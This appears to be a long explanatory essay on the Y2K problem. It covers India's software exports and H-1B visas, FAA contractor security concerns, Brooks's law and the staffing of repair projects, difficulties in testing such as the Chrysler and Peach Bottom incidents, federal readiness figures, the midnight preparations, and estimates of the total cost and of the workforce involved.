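Most figures on Indian software exports come from NASSCOM, the industry's trade association. Desai found that its export totals were within 10% of those from India's central bank, but nobody seems to have checked its figures for Y2K.

domain-b's *Nasscom on Indian software industry* (1999) reports that exports rose from $1.75 billion in 1997–98 to $2.65 billion in 1998–99, and that Y2K work brought in $560 million of the second figure. In August 1999, according to CIOL, NASSCOM said that Indian firms had done more than $2 billion of Y2K work for foreign clients since 1996. If both figures are right, they must have done nearly $1.3 billion of it before April 1998, when total exports were much smaller.

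| Period | Software exports | Y2K share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to March 1998 | About $3 billion | About 40% | Calculated from CIOL and domain-b |
| April 1998 to March 1999 | $2.65 billion | About 20% | domain-b |
| April to June 1999 | About $0.8 billion | Almost 20% | CIOL |

The 40% is the weakest figure because it depends on a round number that a trade association announced and an estimate of early exports based on later growth rates. It may still be roughly right, since companies that began early would have sent out their code in 1997 and early 1998, and other exports were growing quickly.

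Tata Consultancy Services was India's largest software exporter in 1998–99, exporting about $370 million. Wipro exported about $150 million and Infosys about $120 million. Infosys told shareholders that it had capped Y2K work at 25% of revenue, or about $30 million that year, so other firms must have done most of the Y2K work.

India's software industry employed about 200,000 people in fiscal 1998, up from 56,000 in 1990, according to NASSCOM figures in Infosys's filing. If Y2K work earned as much per person as the industry's other work, it would have occupied nearly 30,000 people in 1998–99. The true number was probably lower, because export work tends to earn more per person than work for Indian customers. Even 30,000 would have been only 8% or 9% of the extra Y2K staff Jones thought the United States needed, and some of the Indian programmers were working for clients in Europe and elsewhere.

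### Visas and the argument over a shortage

Programmers who moved to the United States usually needed an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that Congress had capped at 65,000 a year. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024) reports that demand had reached the cap by the mid-1990s, and that about two-thirds of the visas issued in 1999 went to people in computer-related jobs. In October 1998 the American Competitiveness and Workforce Improvement Act raised the cap to 115,000 for fiscal years 1999 and 2000.

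By then the rollover was only 14 months away. If two-thirds of the 50,000 extra visas went to computer workers, the act let in about 33,000 more of them a year, or a tenth of the Y2K shortage Jones had forecast. Many of them would have gone to internet companies and other employers with no Y2K work. Jones had warned in April 1998 that it was too late for imported workers to solve the problem. He also thought the demand was large enough to leave several countries short of the software staff they needed.

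Employers argued that they needed more visas because Americans could not fill the jobs. Infosys, which had an obvious interest, gave investors the vacancy count that the Computing Research Association had found unreliable, and added that American universities had awarded 24,404 computer science degrees in 1995, down from 41,889 in 1986. Degrees had fallen, but computer science graduates were only part of the supply, since firms like Keane were also training liberal arts graduates.

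Critics pointed to modest pay growth in federal figures and to older programmers who could not find work. Both sides could be partly right, because an employer may be unable to fill a job at the pay it offers but could easily fill it at higher pay.

Khanna and Morales used a model of the American and Indian economies to estimate how the visas affected American workers. They compared actual migration from 1995 to 2010 with a scenario in which half as many Indians could come. In the model, the extra migration left the United States with 1.7% fewer American-born computer workers in 2000 and 3.9% fewer in 2010, as some chose other occupations. Those who remained earned 0.3% more in 2000 but 0.6% less in 2010. American workers as a whole gained slightly. On these estimates, the critics were right that the visas harmed American programmers, but the harm was small and had hardly affected their pay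 by the time of the rollover.

### Outsiders in trusted systems

In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that, because of Y2K, almost every organisation had suddenly given outside contractors access to systems that only trusted insiders had used before. A contractor could hide malicious code among thousands of legitimate changes, or study a copy of the program for weaknesses to exploit later. Jones had already listed uncertain security and legal protection among the risks of sending code abroad.

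The committee's example was the FAA, where GAO found that contractors had used foreign nationals to repair or test 15 of the agency's 153 repaired mission-critical systems, including one that manages the flow of air traffic across the country. The FAA could not say who had worked on another four. At a company called Primeon, 36 Chinese nationals reviewed code from eight systems, and neither Primeon nor the FAA had checked their backgrounds. These people were working in the United States on visas or as permanent residents. GAO found no confirmed case of FAA code being sent overseas for repair, but it could not get an answer for some systems.

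The FAA had broken its own policy, which required background checks on most contractor staff, whatever their nationality. Its Y2K office did not know about this requirement. The foreign programmers attracted the attention, but checking only them would have left other contractor staff unchecked.

GAO found no tampering, but it had not been looking for any. The FAA replied that five layers of protection made an intrusion extremely unlikely, a claim GAO had not yet evaluated. In June, GAO's *Information Security* (2000) raised similar concerns about the whole Department of Transportation, to which the FAA belongs. Nextgov's *GAO urges response on FAA security* (2000) reports that in December GAO was still pressing the FAA to test the systems foreign nationals had worked on. Neither GAO nor the Senate committee documented any sabotage or theft by an outside Y2K programmer. This is only weak evidence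 that none occurred, because a year after the rollover the FAA still had not finished the checks most likely to find it.

### Did Y2K make India's software industry?

Live History India's *India's Software Revolution* gives the popular account. Most Indian programmers had learnt COBOL, which American colleges no longer taught, so Indian firms could meet the sudden demand, and the work transformed their industry.

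The industry was growing well before Y2K. Dossani (2005) dates its exports from 1974, and Khanna and Morales report that they rose from about $50 million in the late 1980s to about $200 million in 1993, when few companies had begun Y2K repairs. Growth then sped up to 50% or 60% a year. Y2K and the internet boom, which began at about the same time, both contributed to this. Without Y2K work, exports in 1998–99 would have been about $2.1 billion, still more than the previous year's total including Y2K work.

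Indian software exports kept growing after the rollover, when they should have fallen if the industry had depended on Y2K. In early 2000, CIOL's *Indian software industry grow by 52%* (2000) reported NASSCOM's president saying that the growth projected for that year disproved the "fallacy" of such dependence. That growth was still only a projection, but he turned out to be largely right. Desai shows exports rising from $4 billion in 1999–2000 to $6.2 billion in 2000–01. The second figure includes $550 million of research and development, with no matching entry for the year before. Without it, exports grew by about 41%, compared with about 51% in each of the two previous years. The end of Y2K work may explain some of that slowdown.

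Individual firms could manage the change by moving staff to other work in time. In the last quarter of 1999, Infosys earned only 5.8% of its revenue from Y2K work, compared with 15.6% from work related to e-commerce.

Y2K may have mattered more to Indian software firms for the customers it brought than for the money. *The Indian software services industry* (Arora, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2001) describes most of India's software exports as fairly mundane work, such as low-level programming and maintenance. Y2K repair was work of this kind, so firms could sell it without learning a new business. A team that had gone through a client's old programs line by line was well placed to maintain them afterwards. Infosys told shareholders that it had turned Y2K projects into long-term relationships, and Khanna and Morales write that the projects helped Indian firms build a reputation in America.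 But nobody seems to have counted how many Y2K clients stayed, or how many would have hired Indian firms anyway.

The visas probably had a longer-lasting effect. Khanna and Morales compared Indian college courses with many graduates in the United States to courses with few. When Congress raised the visa cap, enrolment grew more on the courses with many, which suggests that students were choosing subjects that might take them to America. Most of these students stayed in India or later returned, and Indian firms could hire them. In Khanna and Morales's model, the extra migration made India's software output 25% higher in 2010. The model does not separate Y2K from other American demand, but students who enrolled because of the 1998 act would mostly have graduated after the rollover.

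The sharper slowdown came later, when growth in India's exports of software itself fell from 38% in 2000–01 to 22% in 2001–02. Desai attributes this fall to the end of the American technology boom.

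## How the work was divided, tested and staffed through midnight

Retirees, trainees, contractors and offshore teams added to the workforce on Y2K projects, but doubling the staff of a software project rarely halves the time it takes. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, he also called this an "outrageous oversimplification".

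Newcomers have to learn the system before they are useful, and the people who teach them have less time for their own work. Suppose ten programmers have three months of work left and their manager adds ten more. The newcomers need three months to learn the system, and teaching them takes half of the original team's time. After three months the project is only half finished, and all 20 people need about three more weeks to finish it, so the extra staff have made it late. If the team had a year of work left, adding the same newcomers would let it finish in a little over eight months. On these assumptions, hiring helps only when more than four and a half months of work remain. Brooks's law was therefore a much greater danger to a project in the autumn of 1999 than to one at the end of 1996.

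Some tasks also take the same time however many people work on them. If a trial run of the year-end accounts takes a weekend, ten programmers will wait as long for the result as one. And when a manager adds people halfway through, somebody has to divide the remaining work again. Brooks gave the example of a late three-person project. In a passage quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, he concluded that adding staff would produce "a poorer product, later" than giving the original three a new schedule. Y2K managers could not reschedule the rollover, so their alternative to hiring was triage, which reduced the work.

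People on the same project also have to keep each other informed. Each person in a group of n can confer with n − 1 others, and every link joins two people, so there are n(n − 1)/2 links. A group of 100 has 4,950. The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law* states that the expected gain from splitting work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, but the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number.

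Managers can avoid most of these links by dividing people into teams. Ten teams of ten have 45 links inside each team, or 450 in total. If each team names one person to deal with the other teams, those ten people add another 45 links, for a total of 495. The medium-sized company described by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology needed 50 programmers if it had three years and at least 150 if it had one. In a single group, tripling the staff would increase the number of links about ninefold, from 1,225 to 11,175. In teams of ten, the number would rise from 235 to 780, only slightly more than threefold.

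Teams save this much only if ten contacts can settle everything that affects more than one team. On new software projects, the contacts often can't, because programmers are still deciding how the parts will fit together. Y2K teams were repairing systems whose parts already worked together, so they had fewer such decisions to make.

### Repairs that split well and repairs that did not

Windowing suited separate teams because it left the files unchanged. Once the company had chosen a pivot year, each team could repair its own program and put it back into use without waiting for the others. This also made it easier to send code to Bangalore, since a written specification replaced most conversations.

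Date expansion was harder to divide. If 40 programs read the same customer file, 40 programmers could change them separately, but the company had to convert the file and switch to all 40 new versions at once, so it had to wait for the slowest repair. If one new version failed, the company might have to restore the old file and all 40 old programs. Bridge programs let a company switch over in stages, but programmers had to write and test those too.

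Connections between systems caused similar delays, because agreeing on a date format or pivot year with an outside supplier could involve managers and lawyers as well as programmers. Twenty systems that all exchange data with each other have 190 connections, by the same formula that counts links between people. Most systems exchange data with only a few others, but a company that left these connections out of its inventory would not know which ones.

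The scarcest people were often the few employees who understood an undocumented system. If each programmer on a project needed four hours a week of one expert's time, five programmers would take up 20 hours, or half the expert's working week. Fifteen would need 60 hours, so some would have to wait or guess. Hiring more contractors could therefore lengthen the wait for the expert without speeding up the repairs.

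### Why testing was hard to speed up

Smith, Müller and Tilley had estimated that testing took at least half of the work. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that Y2K experts put the share at 40% to 70%. With so much of the work in testing, adding programmers to make repairs could shorten a project only so much. For example, if a project needed 15 months of repair and 15 months of testing, and extra staff cut the repair time by two-thirds, the whole project would still take 20 months.

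American officials brought their deadlines forward to protect the time for testing. In November 1997 OMB moved the deadline for finishing repairs from December 1998 to September 1998, and the deadline for having repaired systems in use from November 1999 to March 1999. Detailed advice on testing came late, however. GAO published a draft of its testing guide in June 1998 and the final version that November (GAO, 2000). By then, agencies should already have spent two months testing their last repairs.

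A team usually began by running the old and new versions of a program on the same present-day data. If the results differed, the repair had probably broken something. The team then ran a clock-forward test, setting the computer's clock to shortly before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watching what happened. It might repeat this for 29 February and 31 December 2000. The test records also needed later dates, because otherwise they would show no customer payments after 1998.

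Setting the clock forward was dangerous on a computer in daily use. A billing system set to January 2000 may send out reminders for bills that are not yet due, and a security program may cancel everyone's password. Teams therefore needed a separate machine with a copy of the data, or time on the main machine at night or at weekends. If a full test takes a weekend, and a system needs three rounds of testing on each of four dates, testing that system takes 12 weekends. There were 26 weekends between OMB's two deadlines, so a single machine could have handled two such systems. A company could fit in more tests by buying or renting another machine, but not by hiring more programmers.

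Power stations had even fewer opportunities to test. Koskinen, the head of the President's Council, said in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Y2K* (1999) that some electricity companies might miss their industry's June target because they were waiting for a shutdown to do the final tests. Tokyo Electric Power ran a simulation in April 1999 during a reactor's scheduled annual shutdown (Europhysics News, 1999).

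Some owners did little testing or had not planned any. The Senate committee cited an autumn 1998 survey in which the American electricity industry had completed only 36% of its repairs and testing. It also cited a GartnerGroup estimate that 64% of hospitals, mostly smaller ones, had no plans to test their repairs. Not every regulator could require tests. At the nuclear briefing, Paul Gunter of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, quoted a memorandum in which staff called independent checks of repaired systems important but found no legal basis for requiring tests. He asked how the commission could assure public safety without them. Its chairman, Shirley Jackson, promised him an answer about the commission's powers.

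### Tests between companies

Companies needed to run end-to-end tests with one another to check that their repaired systems were compatible. They had to set their clocks to the same date simultaneously and keep the test transactions out of their real accounts.

In March and April 1999, the US securities industry ran a joint test on weekends, when the markets were closed. The Securities Industry Association, the trade body for American brokers and investment banks, led the test. Several hundred firms set their systems to dates around the rollover, made mock trades with each other, and followed those trades through the exchanges to the clearing houses that settle payment. Testing jointly saved a lot of work, because 400 firms testing in pairs would have needed 79,800 separate tests.

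The Senate committee had praised the industry's "expansive testing" before the joint test began. Brokers could cooperate easily because they already traded through the same exchanges and had the same regulator. Telephone companies also tested whether their networks worked together, and the committee took the first results as a sign that American communications would avoid major trouble. A manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers in different industries had no exchange or clearing house to organise a test, which may be why so many manufacturers relied on written assurances.

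### Chrysler and Peach Bottom

In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. Thomas quotes Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, as saying, "We got a lot of surprises." The security system locked the plant, and nobody could get in or out. The machines that recorded employees' hours also stopped working, so Chrysler could not have paid its staff.

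The faults Eaton described were in the doors and the time clocks. A team checking only the machinery that builds cars would have missed both, and either could have stopped production. Chrysler also had two and a half years left to fix them. The test required closing the plant, and few companies could afford to do that at every site.

Car and engine makers had to account for many small devices. WardsAuto describes a clock-forward test at Ford's engine plant in Windsor, where engines moved down the line on heavy metal pallets. Each pallet carried a microchip that recorded the engine's contents and the current date. A test of the whole line would include the pallets, which someone listing the plant's computers could easily leave out.

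Tests could also cause the failures they were meant to prevent. In early 1999 staff at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania moved a clock forward to check systems that they had already analysed and believed to be ready. The main and backup monitoring systems crashed, every computer screen went blank, and operators had to use manual procedures. According to a summary of the Washington Post's report that Brill (1999) passed on in *Risks of testing a nuclear power plant for Y2K compliance*, a technician had set the test clock wrongly, and the systems were down for seven hours.

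Jackson had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on 11 February about a failure that week at a plant she did not name. The details suggest it was the same failure, although she said it lasted five hours. The test had knocked out a display that showed operators the condition of the reactor. The plant kept running, its separate warning panels still worked, and the failure did not affect the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

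Jackson counted it as good news that a test had found the problem with almost 11 months to go. If the cause was a wrongly set clock, however, the test had found no date fault, only that one mistake could disable both the main system and its backup. That was useful to know, but it was a lot of disruption for a routine check. She also said plants should test early so that several failures did not happen at once. Safety is another reason not to rush testing, because a plant that tests many systems in the same week may have no working backup if two of the tests go wrong.

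### The federal government's progress

Federal agencies reported their progress to OMB every quarter from May 1997. A mission-critical system that needed repair counted as ready only once it had been repaired, tested and put back in use. The table's first figure comes from GAO, and the August 1997 figure comes from Route Fifty's article that year on agencies' repair plans. The next three figures come from Nextgov's *GAO* (1998), those for August and November 1998 from Route Fifty, and those for February and May 1999 from OMB. The figure for the March deadline comes from GAO (1999), and the last figure comes from Nextgov.

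| Date | Systems ready | Systems on the list |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | – |
| August 1997 | 19% | 8,562 |
| November 1997 | 27% | 8,589 |
| February 1998 | 35% | – |
| May 1998 | 40% | – |
| August 1998 | 50% | 7,343 |
| November 1998 | 61% | – |
| February 1999 | 79% | About 6,450 |
| 31 March 1999 (deadline) | 92% | 6,123 |
| May 1999 | 93% | 6,190 |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | 6,175 |

The February 1999 list is calculated from the 1,354 systems that were not ready. The figure of 6,190 comes from Nextgov's *OMB confident most fed systems ready for 2000* (1999).

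In June 1998 Joel Willemssen of GAO told Congress that, at their current pace, agencies would miss the March 1999 deadline. The figures he had showed that readiness had risen by 13 percentage points in six months. At that rate it would have reached about 63% by the deadline and 100% in September 2000. Agencies did miss the deadline, but readiness had reached 92% by then. Koskinen had also been too cautious. As late as February 1999 he expected a little over 70% in the next report and 85% or more at the deadline.

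Extending the headline figure in a straight line gave a poor forecast because the figure counted only finished systems. A system that had been repaired and was halfway through testing still counted as unready. OMB (1999) published figures for each stage, covering the 4,130 mission-critical systems that agencies were repairing or had repaired.

| Stage completed | November 1998 | February 1999 |
|---|---|---|
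| Repair | 90% | 96% |
| Testing | 60% | 87% |
| Back in use | 52% | 76% |

In November 1998 agencies had repaired 90% of these systems but were using only 52% of the repaired versions, so much of the late surge came from work that programmers had done months before. The share that had passed testing rose by 27 percentage points in three months. That seems fast for the stage that was hardest to hurry, so many of those tests had probably been running for some time. Some agencies may also have tested less, or passed systems more readily, as the deadline approached, but the percentages can't show how often that happened.

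Agencies did finish systems faster towards the end, but the shrinking list made the acceleration look greater than it was. Multiplying the percentages by the size of the list gives a rough count of ready systems. This count grew by about 150 a month from November 1997 to August 1998, about 240 a month from then until February 1999, and roughly 350 a month in the last weeks before the deadline. By this measure the monthly rate more than doubled, while the monthly rise in percentage points more than tripled.

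Changes to the list could also make progress look worse. Readiness fell from 21% to 19% between May and August 1997, although few ready systems can have become unready in three months. Agencies were still completing their inventories and had probably added systems that needed repair. OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* later described the 21% as a share of "more than 6,000" systems, but that was the size of the list in 1999. Agencies had listed over 8,500 by August 1997.

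Progress also varied widely between agencies. In its *6th Quarterly Report*, OMB judged progress adequate at nine agencies and inadequate at seven others. The nine had 74% of their systems ready in August 1998, compared with 50% for the government as a whole. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished all its own systems on 5 February 1999, 54 days early.

All these figures depended on what agencies reported. The Commerce Department told OMB in November 1998 that 367 of its 458 critical systems were ready. Its inspector general's review (Department of Commerce, 1999) noted that the department compiled such reports from information supplied by its bureaus and, until shortly before the review, had not checked that information.

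Progress slowed abruptly after the deadline. Readiness rose by only one percentage point in the next six weeks, and agencies took until December to finish nearly all of the remaining 8%. The systems that missed the deadline were presumably the hardest, and some agencies may have pushed to finish the easier ones in time. In December, officials expected only one system, used to command forces on the battlefield, to be unable to operate on 1 January. Its users had another way of doing the work.

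### The last months

Many organisations stopped changing their computer systems in the last months of 1999, because even a small improvement to a tested program could introduce a fault, with little time left to find it. A company that froze its systems in October in effect brought its deadline forward by three months. Staff could then spend those months on final tests and on preparing for failures.

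Each important system needed a contingency plan covering how staff would notice a failure, who could decide to switch to a fallback, and how long the fallback would last. The Senate committee reported in February 1999 that restoring a failed mission-critical system would take 3 to 15 days on average and cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million. A fallback that lasted only a day or two, like dosing chlorine by hand at the hypothetical water company, could run out before the system was restored.

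Koskinen thought that organisations planning to fix on failure were taking a serious gamble. If their systems failed, they would probably be at the end of "a very long line" of others wanting help. Programmers who could handle an ordinary year's breakdowns might not be able to handle that many in one week. A large company could keep its own staff on duty over the holiday, but a small one that relied on an outside contractor might have to wait.

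Regulators and campaigners disagreed about how much rehearsal was enough. Gunter's group petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a Y2K emergency drill at each of the 103 American reactors, after which operators could have shared what they learned. The group also asked for a 60-day supply of fuel for the emergency generators. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan replied that some of these demands would fail any cost-benefit test and that the group had not justified the 60-day figure. He also complained that the petition had arrived in December 1998 with a request for one measure by 1 January.

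The commission held a smaller exercise on 15 October 1999. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Conducts Full-Scale Emergency Preparedness Exercise in Preparation for Y2K* (1999), 11 nuclear power plants and three fuel facilities took part, along with the commission's headquarters and regional centres. Its staff practised responding to failures and to plants' requests to relax rules temporarily. For the rollover, the commission planned to staff two monitoring centres and give its inspectors at the plants satellite phones in case ordinary lines failed. Senator Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, was still worried that plants were not planning tests of whether staff could work by hand if their monitoring computers failed, according to comments quoted in IndustryWeek. Operators at Peach Bottom had already had to work by hand by accident.

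### Midnight

On the night of 31 December 1999, companies and government offices had extra staff on duty to watch their systems and fix faults. Some switched to manual operation before midnight so that a date fault could not interrupt them. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called these preparations the largest simultaneous mobilisation of resources ever made for a possible emergency, though it gave no figures for comparison. It later credited the standby staff with stopping small faults from becoming larger failures. Their work also makes it harder to judge how well the earlier repairs had worked, because a fault corrected within minutes might never appear in a public report.

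The President's Council followed events from its Information Coordination Center, staffed by about 175 to 200 people, including senior officials from federal agencies and contractors who ran its data systems. The working groups that had tracked each industry's preparations also collected reports of failures. The centre assumed that every industry was working normally, or "green", unless someone reported otherwise. An incident with a significant effect would change the rating to yellow, and a serious disruption would change it to red. This spared the staff from reading thousands of reassuring messages, but a green rating could mean either that systems were working or that nobody had reported a failure.

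The centre had no power to give orders. In a crisis, it would have been useful because senior officials were in one building, where they could agree on a response and pass it to their own agencies. Staff had started organising the centre late, and the Senate committee reported problems with a December practice run of the reporting system. GAO did not publish its guide to planning for the first day until October.

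The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates the national response to disasters, had about 800 employees on duty at its headquarters, an emergency centre in Virginia and its ten regional offices. Emergency managers in all 50 states and the US territories were also at work and in direct contact with the agency, the first time this had happened ahead of a single hazard. The Senate committee judged that the coordination centre had done its job, but there were no major failures after midnight, so its staff never had to manage the kind of crisis they had prepared for.

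## What it cost, and what happened to the workforce afterwards

John Koskinen told reporters on the morning of 1 January 2000 that the world had spent $200 billion on Y2K, half of it in the United States (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*). The next day, CNN's *When does the new millennium begin?* (Karl, 2000) reported that he had put the worldwide figure at $500 billion. One of the reports may have misquoted him, or he may have been repeating different people's estimates. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that February that organisations had never agreed on how to count the cost, and that the worldwide total might never be known.

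In the most careful study of American spending, the US Commerce Department's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Brown and Campbell (1999) estimated a total of about $100 billion for 1995 to 2001, or $365 per resident. They were confident only that the total would be at least $50 billion and probably no more than $150 billion, because Y2K work was often hard to separate from ordinary maintenance and upgrades.

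The table compares this figure with the other main estimates. IDC, or International Data Corporation, was a market research firm and GartnerGroup's main competitor.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | Coverage | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, early 2000 | $8.34 billion | US federal government | Agencies' reports |
| Federal Reserve staff, 1999 | $65 billion | US, 1998–2000 | Company filings for the business share |
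| Commerce Department, November 1999 | About $100 billion | US, 1995–2001 | Based on the Federal Reserve and IDC figures |
| IDC, October 1999 | $114 billion | US, 1995–2001 | Surveys of about 2,200 organisations |
| IDC, early 2000 | $134 billion | US | Interviews with companies |
| IDC, early 2000 | $320 billion | World | Interviews with companies |
| GartnerGroup, 1996 | $600 billion | World | Lines of code times price |
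| GartnerGroup, by February 2000 | $150–225 billion | US | Not stated |
| Koskinen, 1 January 2000 | $200 billion | World, from 1995 | Not stated |
| A *Newsweek* journalist, by February 2000 | $500 billion | World | Not stated |

Some of these estimates depend on others. Koskinen's council had asked for the Commerce Department's study, so his $100 billion estimate for the United States probably came from it. Many later accounts repeat this figure, but that does not make it more certain.

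The federal total is the most certain, because agencies had to report their spending. Putnam and Myers, in *Familiar Metric Management*, cite an early federal budget of $2.3 billion over two and a half years, when consultants were predicting about $30 billion for the Defense Department alone. The final federal bill was more than three times that budget but less than a third of the consultants' Defense Department estimate. State spending is less certain. *States Spending More Than $3 Billion on Y2K Problem* (Pew Charitable Trusts, May 1999) reported that 43 states were together spending more than $3.3 billion, and the other seven had not supplied figures.

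### Multiplying lines of code

Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) describes how GartnerGroup calculated its $600 billion estimate. The firm assumed that organisations would check and rewrite all 575 billion lines of code in use at $1.10 a line, which comes to about $630 billion. The line count was a guess, and any error in it or in the price changes the total proportionally. ADTmag's *Y2K The cost of test* (2001) puts the world's COBOL business programs at more than 200 billion lines, which would cost about $220 billion at the same price.

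Charles Billingsley, an analyst at the rival firm Input, objected that about 80% of date routines did not need changing because programs never calculated with them. Leaving those out would cut the bill to $120 billion. Bruce Hall of GartnerGroup replied that companies would have to pay to find out which routines they could leave alone. He also doubted the 80% figure, because one client had found about a million date routines in 55 million lines of code and thought 75% of the routines might need fixing. Hall's first point was stronger, since finding and testing cost more than the repairs. His evidence against the 80% figure came from a single client, which had said only that the routines might need fixing.

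Input forecast a total cost of $56 billion, assuming that the 1,000 largest corporations would spend $28 billion and everyone else combined would spend the same. GartnerGroup later estimated $300 billion to $600 billion, with about $200 billion of it in the United States, according to QSM's *Estimating Millennium Resources*.

Forecasts also differed in what they included. Strassmann (1997) put the cost for the United States alone at $294 billion, including Capers Jones's estimate of $100 billion for lawsuits. Strassmann argued that a world total of $600 billion must be too low, because the United States had only 16% of the world's software. His argument holds only if other countries would spend as much on each program as Americans did. IDC later put the US share of world spending at about 42%.

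### Asking companies what they spent

IDC asked companies about their spending, so it did not need to know how many lines of code existed. Its October 1999 estimate covered internal staff time, outside services, hardware and software, but not legal fees or chips in equipment other than computers. Brown and Campbell give the annual figures, and the shares in the table are calculated from them.

| Year | Spending | Share of the $114 billion |
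|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $4.6 billion | 4.0% |
| 1996 | $15.5 billion | 13.6% |
| 1997 | $27.3 billion | 23.9% |
| 1998 | $31.9 billion | 28.0% |
| 1999 | $28.9 billion | 25.4% |
| 2000 | $5.2 billion | 4.6% |
| 2001 | $0.6 billion | 0.5% |

Federal Reserve staff estimated business spending from companies' SEC filings, then added $10 billion for the federal government and $5 billion for state and local governments. Their total was $65 billion for 1998 to 2000. IDC's estimate of $114 billion covers a longer period, and its figures for those three years add up to $66 billion. The close match is partly luck, because the staff thought their business figure might be too low, and their federal figure turned out to be too high. Even so, two different methods gave similar results, which makes an American total of several hundred billion dollars hard to believe.

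The International Y2K Cooperation Center, in a passage Thomas quotes, gave IDC's figure for the United States as $34 billion, while the Senate committee's report gave $134 billion. The smaller figure covers only 1999. That year accounts for 25.4% of the total in IDC's October series, and $34 billion is the same share of $134 billion. IDC seems to have raised the whole series by about 18%. It may have counted more kinds of cost, since its later interviews also covered contingency planning and staff on duty at New Year.

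IDC's worldwide estimates also changed. In 1998 it estimated $297 billion from a survey of 12,000 businesses and, according to Flood, claimed to be accurate to within 5%. A calculation in *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) implies a total of about $284 billion in early January 2000. In February the Senate committee quoted $320 billion, 8% above the 1998 estimate, so either IDC had changed what it counted or its margin was too narrow.

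The *Newsweek* journalist's estimate of $500 billion and the top of Thomas's range of $300 billion to $500 billion are both well above IDC's total, and neither has a stated method. An estimate of about $300 billion has the best support, though it relies heavily on one firm's surveys.

Spending also varied widely between countries. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided IDC's spending figures for 1999 by the number of telephone lines, a crude substitute for the number of computers. This gave $195 a line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The center pointed out that countries that started later could use tools that early starters had paid to develop.

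### What the spending displaced

Dataquest's *Y2K Is Worse Than Anyone Thought* equates $8 billion with 0.1% of American gross domestic product (GDP), which puts annual GDP at about $8 trillion. On that basis, $100 billion was about 1.25% of one year's GDP, or less than 0.2% a year when spread over seven years. Even in 1998, the most expensive year, IDC's $31.9 billion was only about 0.4%. The economy was growing, so the true shares for the later years were slightly lower.

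Computing departments felt the cost much more. IDC expected Y2K work to take up 6% of computing budgets worldwide in 1998, and found that companies were paying for much of it by dropping or postponing other projects.

The reported cost of Y2K work depends partly on whether existing staff time is counted. Suppose a company moves ten of its own programmers, who together cost $1.2 million a year to employ, to Y2K work for a year. The reported cost is $1.2 million if staff time is included, but nothing if only extra spending is counted, because their salaries were already in the budget. The company's real loss is the work they would otherwise have done. The Senate committee noted that a large percentage of Y2K spending came from existing computing budgets, but Brown and Campbell still counted it as a cost. They argued that, with the economy close to full employment, the money and people came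 at the expense of other investment and consumption.

Counting new equipment could instead overstate the cost. Brown and Campbell wrote that some Y2K spending might be "shifting forward" useful purchases that companies would have made eventually. Suppose a company planned to buy a $10 million system in 2002 but bought it in 1999 to avoid repairing the old one. A survey might count the full $10 million as Y2K spending. But at 6% interest, the company could have set aside $8.4 million in 1999 and had $10 million by 2002, so buying early cost it only about $1.6 million. It also got to use the better system three years earlier, though it would probably have to replace it sooner too. Brown and Campbell did not estimate how much of the $100 billion was spending of this kind.

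Purchases brought forward to 1999 would also reduce spending in later years. In May 1999 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveyed 37 forecasters, who on average expected Y2K to add 0.3% to output that year and subtract 0.3% in 2000. They attributed this mainly to companies building up stocks and changing when they bought equipment.

### How many people the money could have paid for

None of these estimates separates wages from equipment. Most of the cost lay in finding faults and testing, so much of the money probably went on people's time. But some organisations replaced a lot of equipment. New York Presbyterian Hospital checked more than 57,000 medical devices and discarded many of them, according to Hoffman and King.

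The spending totals put a rough limit on the size of the workforce. Siliconindia's *What Will Happen To Y2K Programmers?* (1999) assumes that an average software professional cost an employer $10,000 a month, including overheads. At that rate, IDC's $31.9 billion for 1998 would have paid for about 266,000 people for the whole year if it had all gone on staff, or about 133,000 if half had gone on equipment and software. NIST, the US standards agency, counted 585,000 programmers and 697,000 software engineers in the United States in 2000, so Y2K work may have occupied the equivalent of a tenth to a fifth of them at its peak.

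In 1998, experts expected the work to take 300,000 to 500,000 programmers. The spending figures suggest it took fewer, though unpaid overtime and cheaper programmers abroad would raise that estimate. Partly automated tools could explain a smaller workforce. In comments on GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), OMB said these tools had made programmers more productive and removed the concern about a shortage.

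### Layoffs before the rollover and after it

Some teams broke up before anyone knew whether their repairs had worked. Enterprise Systems Journal wrote in June 1999 that many companies had finished most of their reprogramming and advised programmers to start planning for other work. By November, a columnist in Siliconindia had heard four or five reports of layoffs. One large systems integrator, which builds and connects computer systems for clients, had reportedly dismissed nearly 10,000 software staff. An airline had let about 200 go, some because their Y2K work was over, and said other local firms had hired most of the 200. The columnist did not name the companies, so these figures are hard to check.

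Keeping on a team of 100 people with nothing to do from October to December would cost $3 million, at $10,000 a month each. But if a company let them go and a serious fault appeared in January, the programmers who understood the system might be working somewhere else. Companies that had moved their own employees from other projects could avoid this problem by moving them back.

Few people in finance expected mass layoffs. American Banker's *Many Programmers Can Expect Ample Work Even After Millennium* quoted Bruce Webster, who chaired a club for Y2K programmers in Washington. He said everyone in the field was looking forward to doing something else, and he expected many to leave for more interesting work. The article also cited more than 340,000 unfilled computing jobs, a figure close to the trade association's count that the Computing Research Association had found unreliable.

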